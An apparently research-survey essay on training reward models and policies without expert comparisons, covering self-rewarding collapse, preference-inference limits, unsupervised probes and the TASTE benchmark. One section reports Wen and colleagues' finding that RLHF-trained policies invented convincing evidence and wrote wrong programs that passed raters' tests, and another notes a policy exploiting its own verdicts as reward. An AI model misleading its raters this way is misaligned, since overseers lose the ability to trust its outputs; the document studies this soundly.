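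In 25 runs that each trained a model on a single problem with a confidence reward, the model's top answer changed between right and wrong in only three. In training on about 17,000 problems, five rewards based on confidence or voting all improved a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at first, then made it worse. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, and rewarding low entropy led to repetition. Majority voting worked for longer, but even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

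With majority voting, training stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. This may explain why Prabhudesai and colleagues saw lasting gains on AIME, with 30 problems, and on another competition set with 83. In one test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems for which nearly all the majority answers were wrong. The model became certain of the wrong answers, yet its accuracy on other problems improved, so better test scores don't show that the rewards were correct. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally.

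*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) argues that a theory that treats each problem separately can't explain why training on larger sets of problems collapses. Training on one problem also shifts the model's answers to others, and with many problems these shifts can reinforce one another. Removing the main shared shift prevented one form of collapse, but in a neural network another form occurred instead and accuracy still suffered.

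Wrong labels do appear to be the main cause. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compared training on all majority-vote labels with training on only the correct ones. The first run improved and then deteriorated rapidly, while the second stayed stable. In the first run, the labels became steadily less accurate before performance fell, because the model's earlier mistakes had already influenced the answers being voted on. Removing the wrong labels requires knowing the correct answers, so the experiment helps explain the failure but does not offer a practical fix.

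Yang and colleagues warn that the less a reward depends on independent evidence, the more exposed it is to correlated errors and exploitation. A model can sometimes produce such evidence itself when checking is easier than solving. In a test by He and colleagues, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right combination is hard, but checking one takes only arithmetic. They used the model's verdicts on its own solutions as the reward. The verdicts became less accurate around training step 200, as the policy began to exploit them, but then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. The base model needed a carefully chosen checking prompt, while an instruction-tuned version of the same size succeeded with both prompts they tried.

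## Are expert comparisons necessary?

ICM used no preference labels, and the web-text reward models learned without anyone judging the quality of an answer. On some tests, both did about as well as models trained on ordinary human choices. However, several results, some of them theorems, count against the idea that unlabelled data already contains the signal that expensive expert comparisons provide. None of these results shows that the information missing from unlabelled data has to come from comparisons.

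### Every criterion has a reverse

In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou and colleagues point out that a criterion for ranking answers often has a reverse that ranks them in the opposite order, which is one reason POLAR's pretraining leaves out every criterion. More unlabelled data of any kind won't help choose between a criterion and its reverse if nothing in the data favours one over the other.

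With pseudo-labels, the symmetry is exact. In the earlier SURF example, two clips scored 12.3 and 7.0, so the reward model gave the first clip a 99.5% chance of winning. If we multiply every score by −1, the second clip gets that 99.5% chance instead. Both versions pass the threshold, and each has a loss of 0.005 on its own pseudo-label. We can tell the two versions apart only by checking them against the teacher's answers.

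One reply is that most unlabelled data isn't symmetrical, because the people who wrote the web pages and described the photos were mostly trying to make sense and to report what they saw. But the reward models learned to prefer true continuations and original captions only because the researchers decided, once for every pair, that these should be preferred. If they had made the opposite choice, the same program would have trained a reward model to prefer the blue fence.

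### Inferring what people want from what they do

A system could observe people's behaviour instead of asking them for comparisons. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a limit on this approach. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

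Suppose Ana always chooses tea over coffee. This could be because she likes tea and chooses well, because she likes coffee and chooses as badly as possible, or because she doesn't care and takes tea out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally in their first theorem that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour.

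Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function. They define the reverse of a planner by

(−p)(R) = p(−R)

and it follows that

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

Reversing both the planner and the reward function therefore leaves the behaviour unchanged and takes only a short addition to the program, so we can't use simplicity to tell what Ana wants from its exact opposite. Simplicity also favours empty explanations, such as that Ana wants to do exactly what she does at every moment.

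The result assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. It also assumes that the planner can be anything and that the programming language is a "reasonable" one, in which operations such as reversing a function are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic account of a person's wants and biases is more complex than the empty explanations, but they present this as a conjecture.

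They solve this by adding what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want or how rational they are. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must already share some of them.

The theorem applies to comparisons too, because choosing A over B is also behaviour. A teacher who always picked the worse clip would give the same answers as a sincere teacher with the opposite taste. Reward modelling avoids this problem because the Bradley–Terry loss makes the normative assumption that people pick the better item more often than not. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that such assumptions can fail when people make systematic mistakes. Their result shows that some assumption about people is necessary, but it does not favour comparisons over written instructions. Comparisons have a practical advantage,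 because it is safer to assume that people answer sincerely when asked which of two things is better than to assume that everything they do reflects what they want.

### Consistency can pick out the wrong feature

ICM relies on the idea that correct labels fit together. Contrast-Consistent Search, the older method that ICM beat on school maths and TruthfulQA, relies on a simpler version of it. As *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) describes, a program gives a language model each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and records the model's internal activity. A small classifier, called a probe, converts the two recordings into probabilities y and n that each answer is true. Training minimises

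loss = (y − (1 − n))² + (the smaller of y and n)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. Together, they train the probe to be consistent and confident without using any correct answers.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that this loss isn't specific to truth. For any property that a question either has or lacks, such as mentioning an animal, a probe that detects only that property can reach the lowest possible loss. If the probe outputs y = 1 and n = 0 for questions that mention an animal, and y = 0 and n = 1 for the rest, both terms of the loss are zero for every question. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a simple probe could produce these outputs.

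The researchers therefore tested what training does find, using Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and film reviews that the methods were supposed to sort into positive and negative. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. Two simpler unsupervised methods sorted the reviews by the added word instead, and so did Contrast-Consistent Search from many of its 50 random starting points.

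In a more realistic test, each prompt stated that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. In another test, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes trained with Contrast-Consistent Search reproduced her mistakes, but the simpler methods mostly did not. A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all the experiments.

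Newer methods partly address this by naming the target concept in their prompts. Even so, Canavan and colleagues found that most of the methods they tested were less accurate when a character agreed with a random solution. A preference can also be too obscure to find, as it was for ICM with the poems about the sun.

Another reply, which Farquhar and colleagues attribute to Collin Burns, is that few features of a model behave like truth, so researchers could list them all and choose the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect the list to be long, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs is roughly consistent. They also accept that people may be unable to label what a superhuman model knows. They leave open which of the two problems is harder.

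### Raters can learn to approve the wrong answers

The case for doing without experts starts with cost and noise. Dou and colleagues complain that annotators apply different standards and that good labels are slow and expensive to collect. These problems are reasons to use fewer labels, but not to eliminate them. Independent mistakes cancel out over many labels, but mistakes that raters share remain, and a policy can learn to produce outputs that cause them.

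Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this on two tasks, each with a 7-billion-parameter policy. In one, the policy answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote programs. Thirty-five people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Raters earned more when they were right.

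| Source of the training reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | Raters' error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model from ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reward model from public votes on chatbots | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Two simple tests of each program | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

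Approval rose in all three cases, but the outputs were hardly more correct. With the first reward model, the raters' judgments became less accurate than chance. The trained policies invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the raters' own tests. The raters spent at least as much time on the trained policies' outputs as on those of the original policies, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

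When Wen and colleagues trained on the true reward instead, the policies became more accurate and misled people far less, which suggests that the reward was the cause. But the true reward also came from people, who had more time. Three to five people had settled each reading question without a time limit, and others had written an average of 34 tests for each program. The experiment is therefore more a reason to doubt hurried judgement than to doubt human judgement in general.

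The programming result also shows a risk of automatic rewards. The policy was trained without a reward model and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, which the researchers chose to imitate how people check programs. Any signal that covers only part of what matters carries the same risk, including a reward model that grades itself, as in SAVE.

Reading the model's internal activity didn't solve the problem either. The researchers adapted a probing method that had detected bad programs almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on their own policies.

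The best argument for doing without human labels may be that pretrained models already represent many human concepts. For example, ICM's labels predicted the majority's choices on Alpaca slightly better than individual people's labels did. If a model already represents helpfulness, thousands of comparisons are an indirect way to specify it. But it is hard to know which concept the model is using, and whether that concept matches what the people in question want.

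### Nine comparisons to choose a direction

These arguments are compatible with a middle position, in which researchers train the reward model mostly on unlabelled data and use comparisons to determine whether a high score means a good answer or a bad one. Researchers already take a similar approach when they evaluate Contrast-Consistent Search. The method sorts answers into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true, so they use correct labels to decide.

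Suppose unlabelled data has taught a network to place answers along a single line, with cautious answers at one end and bold ones at the other. We don't know which end people prefer. We ask for nine comparisons between a cautious and a bold answer, each of which has an independent 75% chance of reflecting the true preference, and go with the majority. The majority is right if at least five comparisons are right. The chances of exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine right answers add up to

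0.117 + 0.234 + 0.300 + 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.951

Nine comparisons are therefore enough to determine the direction with about 95% confidence, even if the network has placed millions of unlabelled answers on the line. If each comparison were right only 60% of the time, nine would give 73% confidence, and we would need about 65 to reach 95%. If the raters shared a bias that made most of them choose wrongly, asking more of them would make us more confident in the wrong direction.

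The number of comparisons needed grows quickly when the directions of more qualities are unknown. Nine comparisons for each of 20 separate qualities, such as caution, length and formality, would total 180, but the chance of getting all 20 directions right would be only 0.951²⁰, or 37%. Raising that chance to 95% would require 27 comparisons per quality, or 540 in total.

Trade-offs are also harder to learn than directions. Most real pairs involve one, such as a longer answer that includes one more useful detail. To judge them, the reward model needs an estimate of how many extra words the detail is worth. One comparison shows only whether the person's limit is above or below the number of extra words in that pair. If the answers were always right, ten well-chosen comparisons could identify the limit among 1,000 possible values. An answer that is right 75% of the time carries at most 0.19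 bits instead of 1, so identifying the limit reliably takes at least 53 comparisons. Twenty qualities have 19 such trade-offs, which raises the minimum to about 1,000 comparisons, and the limits may be different for a poem and a tax question.

This calculation treats every quality separately, whereas a trained network can apply what it learns about one to others. It may still help explain why REED could teach a simulated robot to walk with 50 comparisons, while POLAR's developers used 150,000 human rankings even after extensive pretraining. Judging whether an answer is good involves many more trade-offs than judging whether a robot is walking.

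### Adding reasons to the choices

A person who explains a choice gives more information than the choice alone. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these explanations help a generative reward model, which writes a critique of two answers before choosing one. Training usually rewards such a model only for choosing correctly. With just two options, the model can often choose correctly after writing a bad critique, and training then reinforces both the critique and the choice.

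The training data had 60,000 labelled pairs, and 12,000 of these came with a critique by a person. From the human critiques, a second model learned to list the points that a good critique of any given pair should make. A third model checks which of these points the reward model's critique covers correctly (m), leaves out (u) or gets wrong (e). The critique's score is

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that covers three points correctly, omits one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. A correct choice earns a reward of 1 plus half this score, here 1.33, while a wrong choice earns nothing, however good the critique is.

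| Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Rewarded for correct choices only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Rewarded for critiques as well | 69.2 | 70.3 |

The better reward model also produced a better policy. The policy's score for following strict instructions fell from 84.8 to 83.7 when it trained with the reward model that had learned only from choices, but rose to 87.1 with the one that had also learned from critiques. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 15.2 to 19.2 with the choices-only model and to 21.4 with the other.

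Li and colleagues also varied the number of human critiques, using none, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000. Accuracy and the quality of the written critiques improved as the number rose, and even the smaller sets helped. Because every run used all 60,000 preference labels, the experiment measures what critiques add to comparisons but can't show what would happen without comparisons. The source of the benefit is also uncertain, because a much stronger language model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned the human critiques into lists of points and graded sample critiques against them. The run with no human critiques also lacked this help.

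### Choosing between research proposals

If pretrained models already contain expert judgement, they should be able to predict experts' choices in a field that their training data covers extensively. *TASTE*, a benchmark published by Baig, Joren and Benton in August 2026, tests this with proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

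The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choices on 60% of the benchmark's 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other experts. The other models scored as low as about 41%, and none of them did clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. With only 92 pairs, luck can move a score by about 10 points either way, so it is hard to rank the models or conclude much from a score below 50%.

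The experts' 77% also overstates how reliable they are on typical pairs. The benchmark keeps only judgements that the expert was strongly confident in after discussion, and only when the expert's two scores were at least 2 points apart. Across all judgements before discussion, experts agreed with one another only 53% of the time on proposals that answered the same question, so one expert's choice on a typical pair would be a poor guide to another's. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that they were strongly confident in after discussion.

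A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the experts nor the models had a fair chance. The experts had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models had no web search and wrote little before answering. Extra thinking did help Fable 5, which scored 48% on its lowest effort setting and 60% on its highest.

The models read the same scoring guide as the experts but didn't always follow it. They were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but they did so anyway. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Examples of experts' preferences helped some models but not others. In their explanations, the models often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like. Baig and colleagues didn't train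 any model on the experts' choices, so models might still learn from training on more comparisons what they didn't learn from the guide and examples.

### Labelling, stating the criterion and checking

Experts can label pairs, state the criterion or check the result. Whether they are necessary depends on the task, and the evidence differs for each.

Researchers have reduced labelling more than any other job people do. Yang and colleagues describe five levels, L0 to L4, based on who does the ongoing work during training. At L0, people judge every item, and at L1, a reusable evaluator applies criteria that people supplied. At L2, rewards no longer depend on human evaluation. At L3, models also generate their own tasks, and at L4, which is still an ideal, the policy, rewards and tasks all develop together. Even at L4, people may have set the objectives and safety constraints and may carry out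 independent audits. A higher level doesn't mean a better or safer system.

Somebody always has to specify the criterion, but this can take very little effort. ICM used the words "helpful and harmless", and the caption researchers chose which words to swap. Comparisons are most valuable when people recognise what they want but can't fully describe it, as with an elegant backflip or a promising research proposal. In those cases the labels also specify the criterion, so removing them loses information recorded nowhere else.

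Checking requires evidence that the training signal didn't supply. The check also has to be specific, since two caption-trained reward models tied on one benchmark but differed clearly at spotting invented details. It also has to allow enough time, since a few minutes was not enough for the raters checking results in Wen and colleagues' study.

About 1,000 independent comparisons are enough to measure a reward model's accuracy to within 3 percentage points, however large its training set. A team that can't afford to have experts label its training data may still be able to pay them to examine 1,000 pairs carefully.
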